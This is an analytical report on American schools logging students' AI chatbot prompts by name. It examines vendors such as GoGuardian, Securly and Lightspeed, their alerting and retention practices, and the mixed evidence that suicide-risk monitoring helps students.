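# The Safety Value and Surveillance Costs of Logging Students' AI Prompts by Name

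## How a student's prompt becomes a named record

Student activity monitoring is software that tracks what students do on school accounts, devices or networks. Over the past decade, American middle and high schools have bought it to scan students' email, documents, web searches and social media for signs of suicide, violence or rule-breaking. Vendors have extended it to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Prompt capture copies what a student types into a chatbot (the prompt), usually with the chatbot's answer, into a log the school can read. If each entry in the log can be traced to a particular student, the practice is called identity-linked logging.

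Logging prompts by name may let a counselor reach a student in time. It also records, under the student's name, questions the student may have asked nobody else. How far it does either depends mainly on when the software attaches the name to the prompt and who can read the two together afterwards.

### Why American schools monitor

The oldest reason is the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in 2000. It requires schools that take federal discounts on internet service to filter obscene material and adopt a safety policy that includes monitoring what minors do online. The Georgia Department of Education, in its *CIPA Summary*, tells districts that the law does not require them to track any identifiable user, and the FCC, the federal communications regulator, has given schools the same advice. Many schools seem to have read the law more strictly. The Center for Democracy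 and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online, found that schools monitored mainly to meet what they took to be legal requirements, and its *Hidden Harms* builds on that research. In comments to the FCC, CDT (2021) asked it to explain the difference between "monitoring" and "tracking".

School shootings led districts to expand their monitoring. Herold (2019) described a Texas district that hired a company called Social Sentinel to scan public social media posts, including those of adults. When a comic book artist tweeted "I would die for you" about her cats, automated alerts went to the district's superintendent, its police chief and two other directors. Youth suicide was another motive. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes administrators, short of money and staff, turning to companies such as Bark,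 Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly to find students at risk of harming themselves.

Remote learning then moved the school day onto laptops at home, and a RAND study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), treats the adoption of these tools as a natural step in that move. According to Education Week's *Teachers Are Watching Students' Screens During Remote Learning* (2021), classroom monitoring tools could also run on a student's personal computer if the student opened a school account there and Chrome synced its extensions.

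Chatbots are the latest addition. Securly data reported by Education Week (2026) show that ChatGPT accounted for 42% of students' AI interactions, Securly's own school chatbot for 28% and Gemini for 21%, though the data are not nationally representative. Some of this use is personal. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), CDT's latest survey report, found that 42% of high school students said they or a friend had turned to AI for mental health support. Among students who talk with AI for personal reasons, 31% said they did so on a device, tool or program from their school.

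### One prompt, from keyboard to export

Dana, an invented tenth-grader, opens ChatGPT on her school laptop at 9:40 on a Sunday night and types, "write my hamlet essay for tomorrow, i cant do it, i dont see the point of anything lately."

Dana signs in to the laptop with her school account, so her identity is known before she types anything. A browser extension then copies her prompt and ChatGPT's reply. *How K-12 Districts Can Monitor Student AI Use Without Blocking It*, by Lightspeed Systems, describes such an extension for ChromeOS, Windows and macOS, with a read-only log for the district staff it calls Owners. If Dana had used a chatbot supplied by the school, the supplier would already have the text and would not need an extension. Each entry in GoGuardian's log contains the prompt, the answer, the AI tool, the student, the date and time, and a code that groups the messages of one conversation.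 Dana's name is therefore attached to her prompt when it is captured, before any person or program has judged what she wrote. An administrator with access to the reports could open the entry from then on. If she had used ChatGPT's phone app instead, GoGuardian would have captured nothing.

Next, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores the conversation. GoGuardian uses a large language model that labels each conversation Appropriate, Concerning or Needs Context. The label is based on the intent in the student's prompts, not on the chatbot's answers, and one clearly concerning part makes the whole conversation Concerning. The company lists three kinds of concerning intent: academic dishonesty, explicit content and getting around the school's filter. Dana's request for a finished essay fits the first. Her last eight words fit none of them, though another vendor's classifier,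 built to find self-harm, might flag those words and not the essay request. What counts as dangerous depends on what the vendor and the school have decided to look for. GoGuardian tells administrators to use the labels to decide what to read first, and to read the whole transcript before acting.

Some vendors have their own staff review what the classifier flags before they contact the school. One is Gaggle, which scans students' school accounts. For web searches, Gaggle (2023) said its reviewers take no action on curriculum-related searches, email the school about questionable content, and phone immediately about a possible emergency. One reviewer whom Gaggle profiled typically receives only a short excerpt and starts by checking for earlier flagged items from the same student. A stranger at a private company may therefore read Dana's sentence alongside anything else of hers the software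 has flagged.

If the reviewer or the software judges the entry serious, it sends an alert with Dana's name so that someone can check on her. Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* lists superintendents, counselors and principals among the possible contacts. If three attempts to reach them fail and a child's life seems to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks local authorities for a wellness check. Some schools involve the police sooner. RAND researchers, writing in Time, reported from their interviews that many schools send suicide-risk alerts straight to local law enforcement on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available. On a Sunday night, a police officer could be the first person to read Dana's words with her name attached. In the survey for CDT's *Out of Step* (2025), 23% of teachers who answered a question about after-hours alerts said that someone in public safety received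 them, and 27% did not know who did.

A student's prompts remain on record after the conversation ends. In GoGuardian's system, an administrator can search for a student by name or email address, read the student's captured conversations in full, and export one conversation or a whole filtered table as a file. The school then has a copy outside the vendor's system, and the safety of that copy depends on how the school handles files. Parents may also see some of the record, since several monitoring companies offer them a portal. Other school staff may have access too. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026), in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, point out that federal privacy law lets school officials open education records without consent if the school finds they have a "legitimate educational interest". An assistant principal looking into something else in April might come across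 what a student typed in October.

### Detecting, naming and keeping

Dana's school decided to look for danger in prompts, to attach a name to what it looked at, and to keep the result. It probably didn't notice that these were three separate decisions. The software makes it easy to treat them as one, since GoGuardian's capture is on by default and a single setting turns the collection of prompts and answers on or off for a whole organization.

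A classifier that detects intent from a prompt works the same way whether the prompt is labeled with a student's name or an ID number. The name matters once an adult has to find the student, which never happens for most entries. Storing the entry is a separate decision with its own purposes. When GoGuardian (2026) launched its prompt log on August 11, the stated uses included checking conversations against academic integrity rules, catching students who paste personal information into public chatbots, and showing districts which AI tools students prefer. A district can learn which tools students prefer from counts alone, but a cheating case requires a name and a stored transcript.

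Detection and record-keeping overlap somewhat. Gaggle's reviewer looks at earlier flags because one bleak sentence may mean little, but a fifth in a month may mean a good deal. A reviewer could see the same pattern if a stable code replaced the student's name, so this is a stronger argument for linking a student's entries than for showing her name to everyone who reads them. Students can still be identifiable under a code, because they type their names, teams and teachers into prompts.

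Schools can combine the three decisions in several ways, and four designs cover most of the ground.

| Design | What the log holds | When a reader sees the name | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full named log | Every captured prompt and answer | At any time | Exposes the ordinary questions of students who raised no concern |
| Flagged entries only | Entries the classifier marked | As soon as the software marks an entry | Loses whatever the classifier missed, and names students over false alarms |
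| Masked log | Entries under a code | After someone unmasks the entry | The text itself may give the student away |
| Totals only | Counts by tool, course or hour | Never | Cannot lead an adult to a student in danger |

A single product can combine aggregate and named data. Securly's *AI Transparency Dashboard* shows administrators total chats, numbers of users and a heatmap of busy hours, along with a list of the students its filters most often turned away from a topic. It hides the students' email addresses until the viewer clicks an eye icon. This protects the addresses from someone glancing at the screen, but the person viewing the log still decides whether to reveal them. A stricter version would leave that decision to someone else.

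Keeping chatbot prompts also has a different effect from keeping email and documents, which schools first used this software to monitor. A student's school email is stored on the school's account whether or not anyone scans it, so a monitoring company adds flags to text the school already had. The school would not otherwise have Dana's exchange with ChatGPT. Capturing the exchange creates the record, and a full named log does this for every question she asks, including schoolwork questions about Hamlet.

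### What fourteen companies offer

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) give the best overview of the industry in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They searched GovSpend, a database of public purchasing records, and an index of education technology products, and found 169 companies that might offer monitoring to schools. They dropped 148 that did not claim to monitor students' social media, communications or browsing, four that did not claim to tie alerts to individual students, and three that had closed. Two coders independently reviewed the websites of the remaining 14, saved between February and June 2024, and then resolved their disagreements.

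Twelve of the 14 companies said they monitored students around the clock, wherever the students were. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, and the other four used an automatic method they did not explain. Thirteen monitored school-issued devices, and five monitored at least some activity on students' own computers or phones. Twelve gave schools a dashboard for handling alerts, six let parents see their own child's information, and four generated "wellness" or "risk" scores for individual students.

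O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six companies had people review automated alerts before they reached the school. That count is probably slightly low, because they coded Gaggle as having no human review. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises human review of every alert, and the company was already describing its review team in 2023. Including Gaggle brings the count to seven, or half of the companies studied.

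The researchers excluded four companies that did not name students. Schools could apparently buy monitoring without named alerts, though most of the market included them. Because the study left these firms out, it cannot show how well such products work or who buys them.

The study relies entirely on what companies said about themselves on marketing pages, as the researchers acknowledge, and one company, Sergeant Laboratories, published almost nothing and declined to answer questions. The study also predates the current prompt logs. Its list of monitored software includes Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, Canvas, social media, web browsers and phone apps, but not chatbots. The general process (automatic scan, flag, named alert, dashboard) still applies to prompt logs, and GoGuardian's and Gaggle's own descriptions largely match it. The counts may not carry over, so "six of 14" is not a reliable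 estimate of the share of chatbot monitors with human reviewers.

### How many schools monitor

Nearly everyone relies on CDT's figures for prevalence. CDT has surveyed teachers, parents and students online since 2020. For *Hand in Hand*, it surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 and 1,018 parents of children in those grades between June and August 2025, using quotas and weights to match the national population. In that survey, 89% of teachers, 87% of students and 50% of parents said their school monitors students' online activity. Another 25% of parents said the school did not monitor, and 25% were unsure. Where schools did monitor, 29% of teachers said the software covered students' personal devices, and 39% said it ran outside school hours.

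The share of teachers who report monitoring has hardly changed in years. It was also 89% in the survey for CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), when 78% of parents said their child's school monitored students. By 2024 the parents' figure had dropped to 45%. Schools cannot have switched off the software on that scale while their teachers kept reporting it, so the parents' answers are better evidence of what parents know than of what schools do.

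In its surveys, CDT defines monitoring as any technology that tracks students' online activity, from login times to the contents of screens, emails and searches. A school where teachers can see which tabs are open counts the same as one that stores every chatbot conversation, so the 89% figure does not show how many schools capture prompts.

In 2024 CDT asked students which consequences of monitoring had happened to "you or another student at your school", and 20% of those in monitored schools reported contact with law enforcement. These percentages show how many students have heard of such an event at their school, not any one student's risk. If a school of 1,000 students had a single widely known arrest, all 1,000 could truthfully answer yes, though the rate per student would be one in a thousand. The percentages still matter for whether students feel watched, but they may rise or fall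 with gossip. CDT is also an advocate on this subject, but it prints its question wording and sample sizes, so readers can make the correction themselves.

Its surveys contain one early sign that monitoring was extending to chatbots. In 2024, two years before GoGuardian launched its prompt log, 24% of teachers said their training had covered how to use student activity monitoring to detect AI use on assignments.

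## Prompt capture in GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed

GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Systems all sell web filters to schools, and over roughly the past year each has added a way for staff to read students' chatbot conversations. Each company also scans those conversations for signs of danger, but through a separate product, so the safety value of the conversation logs can be judged on its own. The companies' own documents suggest the logs add little.

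### GoGuardian's log and its labels

GoGuardian calls its log "prompt visibility." According to GoGuardian's *Review AI Activity with Prompt Visibility*, a trial ran from July 9 to July 24, 2026, and the August release made the log part of GoGuardian Admin, the company's web filter. Because collection is on by default, a district that already had the filter would have started keeping a log unless it turned collection off. Only someone with a particular permission can do that, but staff don't need that permission to read the conversations. Turning collection off stops new text from being added, but GoGuardian does not mention deleting what the log already holds.

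The log covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Google's notebook tool and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. It also records ordinary Google searches and the AI-written overviews above the results. It captures AI Mode only if the district has used Google's admin settings to stop students from sharing page and file content with AI Mode. It does not capture images, audio, uploaded files, or conversations in phone and desktop apps. Logging also doesn't block anything, so if a student asks ChatGPT for a finished essay, ChatGPT writes one, and the school can find out afterwards.

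The page opens with a row of cards showing the total number of interactions, the most popular tool, the busiest classroom and the "Top User", which GoGuardian defines as the student with the most AI activity. Because the ranking counts only volume, the Top User could be a student who pastes in every homework question, one who practices Spanish with Gemini for an hour a night, or one with nobody else to talk to. A table below shows each student's name and email address, the label, the tool, the number of messages and the time spent. Opening a row brings up the transcript, a short AI-written summary that GoGuardian warns may be wrong, and a link to the student's wider activity report. GoGuardian's instructions do not include a step where the administrator gives a reason for looking up a student.

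GoGuardian applies the label "Concerning" only to academic dishonesty, explicit content and attempts to get around the school's filter, not to self-harm, violence or bullying. It counts a request as dishonest if a student asks a chatbot to do most of an assignment, give answers without explanation, hide the use of AI or get past a plagiarism checker. Asking how filters work does not trigger the label.

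If Dana, the invented tenth-grader, had left out her request for a Hamlet essay and typed only that she didn't see the point of anything lately, her prompt would not fit any of the three kinds of concerning request. "Appropriate" wouldn't fit well either, since GoGuardian reserves it for conversations that support learning. Her prompt would probably be labeled "Needs Context", which is for prompts too brief or ambiguous to judge, and an administrator reviewing the Concerning list would not see it. With the essay request included, her conversation does appear on that list, as a case of cheating.

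The Needs Context label also has a drawback for other students. GoGuardian advises administrators to read the full transcript of any conversation with that label, so a student can draw an adult's attention by writing too little for the software to classify.

GoGuardian's stated purpose for the log changed over the summer. In a July 15 blog post, GoGuardian (2026) described prompt visibility as a coming feature of Beacon, its safety-alert product, and put student safety first among its purposes. Four weeks later the company released the log in its web filter instead, and the launch notice (GoGuardian, 2026) led with academic integrity. The blog post may just have been loosely written, but the labels match the launch notice. GoGuardian does tell administrators to follow their district's escalation process if a transcript suggests that a student is at risk, so it expects some of them to come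 across such a student, though they would do so by chance.

### Where GoGuardian looks for danger

GoGuardian's Beacon began scanning conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion chatbot Talkie for signs of self-harm in July 2025 (GoGuardian, 2025), a year before the prompt log existed. GoGuardian could therefore already detect danger in a chat and send an alert naming the student, without letting administrators read everyone else's chats.

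GoGuardian's *How Beacon Works* describes a machine-learning model trained on examples that people with experience of mental health risks had labeled. The model sorts what it finds into five phases:

- Active Planning, for signs that a student may be planning to harm themselves or someone else
- Suicide Ideation, for signs of suicidal thoughts
- Self Harm
- Help & Support, for students who seem to be looking for help
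- Suicide Research

Schools must accept notifications for Active Planning but can switch off the other four. Each alert includes the student's name and email address, a guardian's contact details if the school has supplied them, the web address, any screenshots, and the student's browsing from 15 minutes before to 15 minutes after the event. Alerts are intrusive, but each covers half an hour of one student's browsing, while the prompt log exposes months of conversations by every student who used a supported chatbot.

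GoGuardian lets a district choose who receives alerts based on severity, school and time of day, and Beacon can pass an alert to a second person if the first does not respond. The Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY reported that recipients can include school staff, GoGuardian's round-the-clock crisis team, parents and police.

GoGuardian includes a basic version of Beacon, Beacon Starter, with its web filter at no extra charge. Beacon Starter alerts schools only to Active Planning, the most severe of the five kinds of alert. A district with the filter alone still has the full prompt log. Dana's sentence sounds more like despair than a plan, so in such a district it would probably be in the log under her name, labeled as cheating, and no counselor would hear of it.

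GoGuardian counted more than 122,000 alerts in 2025 in Active Planning, the most severe category, across all the activity Beacon scans. More than 7,000 of them, or about one in 17, were escalated. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since escalation may depend on the level of service a district pays for. Without a figure for what school staff found when they followed up, it's hard to say how many of the 122,000 involved a student in danger.

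### Lightspeed's log and its alerts

Lightspeed Systems is more open about the division between prompt capture and early warning. It describes prompt capture as an audit and reporting tool that does not flag content in real time, and directs districts that want early warning to a separate product, Lightspeed Alert. The log records the exact text of prompts and answers in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, along with the student and the time. The company suggests that districts use it to answer school board questions, write AI policy and establish what a student did.

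A Lightspeed Systems employee who used to teach in California also describes that last use in an account for the company. If a parent insists that a child did not do something online, the employee writes, the district can search its records. The employee calls this evidence rather than surveillance, though a searchable record of what each student typed seems to be both. The employee also dismisses the idea that staff could use the log to find students in trouble, because a district cannot expect its IT team to "manually comb through prompt feeds for safety signals", and says Alert exists for that reason.

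Lightspeed Alert scans AI prompts, documents, email and social media for signs of bullying, self-harm, violence, exploitation, drugs and weapons. If the district has turned on human review, Lightspeed's specialists read what the software flags, rate its severity, and phone and text the district about serious cases. According to Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert*, counselors can now see a current risk level for every student in the district, based on 30 days of activity. Students are therefore rated even if nobody has worried about them.

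Once an alert goes out, the separation between the two products does not limit who reads what. A staff member who opens the alert can see the AI conversation and the student's wider web history in one place, so text that a district collected for auditing can become background to a safety investigation. The Lightspeed employee recalls a recent case with police involvement in which a screenshot of the student's device became critical evidence.

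The log and the alerts also cover different chatbots. According to figures that Lightspeed gave Bloomberg, relayed in Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now*, 45.9% of problematic interactions took place on Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. ChatGPT accounted for 37% and all other services for 17.2%. Alert covers Character.AI, but the site is not among the three tools in Lightspeed's prompt capture or the seven in GoGuardian's, so these logs miss the largest single source of the chats that Lightspeed flagged.

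Those shares partly reflect what schools block. Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools* estimates that about 85% of schools still block most generative AI for most students. A student who cannot open ChatGPT may look for something the filter has missed, and Lightspeed has seen serious alerts from more than 130 AI-related sites. The 45.9% figure suggests that a log built around homework tools would miss many students in crisis, though it is weak evidence of how risky a typical Character.AI conversation is.

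### What Securly found in 1.2 million conversations

Securly divides the work in a similar way. Its dashboard shows how students use AI, its classroom software shows teachers individual prompts, and a separate product, Securly Aware, sends the safety alerts, according to Securly's *The first comprehensive AI transparency solution for K-12 schools* (2025). Securly also lets a district set rules for what students may ask, which GoGuardian's log does not. The system "deflects" a prompt that breaks those rules by blocking it or steering the conversation elsewhere.

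Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) gives more detailed counts than GoGuardian or Lightspeed offers. From December 1, 2025 to February 20, 2026, 116,950 students in 1,312 districts held 1,196,304 conversations with chatbots on school devices. That is about ten conversations per student, over a period that included the winter holidays. The districts averaged only 89 students each in the data, which probably leave out most students in most of these districts.

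The system deflected something in 241,519 conversations, or 20% of the total. Schoolwork accounted for 94.6% of these. Securly gives one example, in which a student pasted in a multiple-choice question about Puritanism. Games made up 2.2%, sexual content 0.9%, firearms and hunting 0.8%, and gambling, drugs and hate about half a percent each. The categories other than schoolwork made up about 13,000 conversations, roughly 1% of all conversations. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) opens by reporting that one in five interactions involved cheating, self-harm, bullying and other problems. The list is accurate, but almost all of those interactions involved schoolwork.

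Securly Aware separately flagged 24,174 prompts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. That is 2.02 flags per 100 conversations and 0.21 per student, or about one flag for every five students. These averages don't show what share of conversations or students were flagged, because several flags could come from the same conversation or student.

The flag count is of prompts, while the total is of conversations, so a student who types ten alarming messages in one evening can add ten flags but only one conversation. The share of conversations with a flag could therefore be well below 2%, and the share of students with a flag well below one in five.

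On the other hand, two flags per 100 conversations may be too low a rate. Only districts that used Securly Aware could contribute flags, but the 1.2 million conversations seem to come from all 1,312 districts. Securly does not say how many used Aware. If districts with Aware produced half the conversations, their rate would be four flags per 100.

Securly also gives no false alarm rate, and it does not separate self-harm from bullying or violence. The 24,174 flags could include 20,000 prompts from students in real trouble or 2,000, and that number matters most to a counselor deciding whether the software is worth the interruptions. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed’s response to AP’s coverage of school safety tech* describes the company's false positives as low but gives no figure.

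Securly's counts do allow a comparison between chatbots, which the company does not make itself.

| Chatbot | Conversations | Flagged prompts | Flags per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 508,218 | 19,580 | 3.9 |
| Gemini | 250,645 | 4,093 | 1.6 |
| Securly AI Chat | 334,244 | 438 | 0.13 |
| All tools | 1,196,304 | 24,174 | 2.0 |

Students' prompts to ChatGPT were flagged at nearly 30 times the rate of their prompts to Securly AI Chat, the company's school chatbot. Teachers may assign Securly AI Chat for particular lessons, which would leave less opportunity for personal conversation. Its guardrails may end a conversation before it becomes worrying. Students may be more guarded with a chatbot that plainly belongs to the school, and in that case a student in distress would be least likely to say so where the school can most easily read it. The counts can't separate these explanations,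 and some of the gap could come from which tools the districts with Aware used.

Klein also reports that Securly flagged 2% of AI interactions as potentially unsafe, against 0.4% of students' web searches. Some students surely tell chatbots things they would not type into Google. Two of the flagged cases in Klein's article, in which Securly told the districts who the students were, involved explicit talk of suicide. But Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said it was too early to explain the gap. The company has spent years refining its detection for searches, while its work on AI chats is new, and a less refined classifier could well flag more harmless text.

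Comparing conversations with searches may also account for much of the difference. A search is one short entry, but a conversation can contain many prompts, any of which could be flagged. If the average conversation contained five prompts, 24,174 flags would come to 0.4% of all prompts, the same as the rate for searches. Securly does not publish the average number of prompts per conversation.

### The market for monitoring AI chats

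All these numbers come from companies that sell monitoring products, and their marketing heavily emphasizes danger. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students’ AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) describes grim warnings to educators before the school year began. Its opening quotes two of them without naming the companies. The warning that the risks of students using AI "can literally be deadly" is from Lightspeed Systems' *AI Is Here. But Is AI Safe for Students?*, and "Student lives depend on it" is from GoGuardian's announcement that Beacon would scan AI chats. According to Gizmodo's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, monitoring companies now watch most American K-12 students, and a GoGuardian employee said AI chats came up in nearly every customer meeting.

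Some of the evidence in the sales material is weaker than it looks. Lightspeed, citing CDT's *Hand in Hand*, tells districts that 42% of students report using chatbots for emotional support, but those students were answering for themselves *or a friend*. Lightspeed also reports more than 10,000 incidents on AI sites in a year, while Securly flagged over twice as many prompts in less than three months. That gap probably reflects how the companies count and what their customers block more than differences between the students.

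Lightspeed also offers a free 30-day safety assessment and a free 14-day audit of AI use. During the safety assessment, Alert runs in the background across a district's schools, and the company then presents what it found, including risky AI use. It promises to call the district if it sees an imminent threat during the trial. Such assessments will almost always find something, because a district of any size has students who type alarming things. The resulting list is persuasive whether or not an alert would have changed what happened next.

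GoGuardian and Lightspeed promote safety alerts and prompt logs together. GoGuardian's July blog post presented alerts and prompt visibility as parts of one effort to catch emerging risks, and Lightspeed calls its log and its alerts complementary. A school board that has just heard about chatbots and suicide could easily approve both, although only the alerts screen for signs of suicide.

### How long the prompts stay

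GoGuardian states the clearest retention period of the three companies. Its web filter keeps report data for up to six months and lists AI Activity among the reports, so a conversation from early September could remain available until early March. GoGuardian's *Privacy Policy for Product Users* gives no retention period for prompts and says the company keeps student information as the school directs. If a district's licenses lapse and it gives no instructions, GoGuardian may wait 365 days before treating the account as closed. It then deletes the data or removes the details that identify the student.

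An administrator can export up to a month of the table at a time, and GoGuardian keeps the file available for download for three months. A file exported on the last day of the six-month limit could therefore remain on GoGuardian's system until nine months after the conversation. GoGuardian's deadlines don't apply to downloaded copies.

Securly and Lightspeed publish no fixed retention period for prompts while a district remains a customer. Securly's *Privacy Policy* lists "AI chat questions" among the information the company may collect, and schools can set a retention period for each service. If a school sets none, Securly deletes the data when it is no longer needed, and no later than 30 days after the contract ends. Under Lightspeed Systems' *Notice*, the company likewise keeps data as long as necessary and deletes it within 90 days after a school ends its license. A school can ask either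 company to delete data sooner. If it never asks and keeps renewing, a student's sixth-grade prompts could still be on file at graduation.

In a list of policy changes, Lightspeed Systems (2025) notes that in 2020 it removed the phrase "or within 90 days" to make clear that it may keep reporting and logging data for longer. The company's AI features also rely on outside AI vendors, which can store the data they receive, including any student text, for up to 30 days to check for misuse.

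When a school connects its email to GoGuardian's Beacon, the company keeps messages that raise no alert for at most 60 days. The prompt log has no such rule for ordinary text. An ordinary question about Hamlet stays available for up to six months, the same limit that applies to a conversation labeled Concerning.

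## Suicide alerts in Polk County and the evidence that monitoring helps

The strongest argument for attaching names to what students write is that nobody can help a student in danger without knowing who the student is. Most other ways of finding these students depend on them speaking up. Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, point out that suicide screening relies on reports from young people themselves, who may underreport suicidal thoughts. Monitoring software instead uses what a student has already written.

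People who receive the alerts describe cases in which monitoring helped. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) quotes a school counselor in Vancouver, Washington, who gets three or four Gaggle alerts a month. In about half of those cases, the district contacts the parents immediately, and the counselor said the family often hadn't known about the problem. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to reach school staff by writing things the student knew they would read. This worked only because the student knew about the monitoring and the writing was linked to the student's name. But the Vancouver counselor has also seen students find ways around the software once they know it flags them.

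So naming students sometimes helps. Schools rarely publish what happened after an alert, so it is much harder to establish how often naming students helps and how many others it harms.

### Seventy-two examinations in Polk County

Polk County Public Schools in Florida, a district of more than 100,000 students, is a partial exception. Officers told the school board in public meetings that the district's safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, that those alerts led to 72 cases under the Baker Act. The law lets authorities hold people against their will for up to three days for a mental health examination if they seem to pose a risk to themselves or others.

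That is about one examination for every seven alerts officers saw, though probably not for every seven things Gaggle flagged. Polk's officers saw about 125 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 800 students, while in Vancouver about one student in ten was the subject of a Gaggle alert in a single year. Polk's officers may have received only the serious cases, or the district may have monitored fewer students or set the software to flag less.

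The 72 cases can be read as rescues. In each one, a person who knew more than the software did assessed the student and concluded that the student might be in danger. If even a few of these students would otherwise have attempted suicide that week, the alerts did what the district bought them to do. Nobody could have reached those students through a log that couldn't be traced to names.

The 72 involuntary examinations can also be read as harm. A student types something, perhaps at home at night, and ends up in a facility they are not free to leave. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging rather than helpful. Students who learn that honest writing can lead to an examination may write less honestly, and so may their friends. The figure also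 doesn't show that a milder response would have failed. For some of these students, a call home or an hour with a counselor might have been enough.

Both readings fit the number because it counts what adults did. Choosing between them would require knowing how many of the 72 the doctors went on to treat, how many a counselor already knew about, and how their rate of suicide attempts over the following year compared with that of similar students whom nobody flagged. The officers' totals include none of these figures, and the district gave the AP no comment. The alerts may well have saved some of the 72 and hurt others.

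The alerts also flagged few students compared with the number struggling. In a 2019 national survey that Sumner and colleagues cite, 18.8% of high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. If about 30,000 of Polk's students are in high school, that rate would mean about 5,600 students, while there were 125 alerts a year. Considering suicide is much broader than being in immediate danger, so this comparison doesn't give a miss rate. But a district that relied on alerts to find struggling students would miss most of them.

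### What researchers have measured

In 2021 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, looked for independent evidence that monitoring software could accurately identify students who were suicidal or in crisis, and found none (Herold, 2021, *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk*).

RAND researchers reached a similar view two years later in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*. They reviewed existing research and conducted dozens of interviews. School staff described real cases the software had caught. Parents, advocates and some staff worried about whether companies could protect sensitive data, and about how little oversight or research there was on accuracy, according to K-12 Dive, a trade publication. The researchers found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. They still thought the software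 could be one useful way to prevent suicide, and recommended that districts consult their communities and tell families about it.

Interviews like these are good evidence that an alert can work but poor evidence of how often alerts do, because staff remember the students an alert led them to and have no alert to remember for the students the software missed. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counselors. Vancouver's three-year Gaggle contract cost $328,036, about as much as one more counselor would have cost over the same period.

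Sumner and colleagues, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the monitoring company Bark, had much better data. They used Bark's de-identified records of school email, documents and web browsing from July 2019 to May 2020. They identified 227 students with a severe alert, meaning a statement of an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm that Bark's reviewers had confirmed was about the student. They matched each student with five others at the same school who had used their accounts about as much and whom Bark had begun monitoring on the same day. Then they compared the milder alerts both groups had set off beforehand, in eight categories such as depression, cyberbullying, profanity and violence.

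Students with earlier alerts in one category had about four times the odds of a later severe alert as students with no earlier alerts. The odds were 15 times as high for students with alerts in three categories and 79 times as high for those with alerts in five or more, though that last estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 180.

The researchers measured later alerts, not the "suicide-related behaviors" in the paper's title. They acknowledge that they had no hospital records or other health data, and they knew of no study that had linked such data to students' online activity. The early warnings and the outcome therefore both came from Bark's software reading the same accounts. A student who writes openly about bad days on a school account will tend to set off mild alerts and then a severe one, while an equally desperate student who writes nothing will set off neither and be counted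 as having no crisis. The study supports the claim that Bark's milder alerts predict its severe ones, but it doesn't show that an alert prevents anything, because the researchers didn't follow what schools did next.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint, compares youth suicide rates in 65 counties where schools kept using GoGuardian's Beacon with those in 1,236 control counties from 2018 to 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares how rates changed in each group, so that a rate that was always low isn't mistaken for an effect of Beacon. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate in the Beacon counties was 26.4% lower than in the control counties, and the gap remained after adjustments for demographics and region.

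This is the best evidence so far that monitoring saves lives, but there are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The method assumes that without Beacon the two groups' suicide rates would have kept moving together. But the pandemic fell between the before and after periods, and counties went through it very differently. A district that buys suicide-alert software and keeps using it may also have hired counselors or trained its teachers. Youth suicides are also rare enough that a few deaths can change a small county's rate sharply.

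A county's suicide rate also includes students in districts that didn't buy Beacon. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people, it would have had to cut suicides among them by more than half to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. That would be an extraordinary result for software that reads only school accounts and devices. The preprint warns that it supports only limited conclusions about cause, and 2022 is too early for its findings to reveal much about chatbots.

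GoGuardian (2025) was less cautious. Its September press release cited the county figures under the heading of a "proven track record" and added that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. Prevented harm can't be observed, so a number like this has to be worked out from alerts and an assumption about what each student would otherwise have done. Depending on that assumption, the total may include students who would never have hurt themselves and students whom a friend or teacher would have reached anyway. A count of confirmed interventions would be a more modest claim that someone outside the company could check.

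According to the same release, the Neosho district in Missouri once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average and then reported no suicides in four years. This is weak evidence that the software helped, because a district that buys it after a terrible period will usually have a better one next, with or without the software. Officials in Owasso, Oklahoma, which has used Gaggle since 2016, told Bryan and Lurye that they believe it has saved lives but don't track how well it works.

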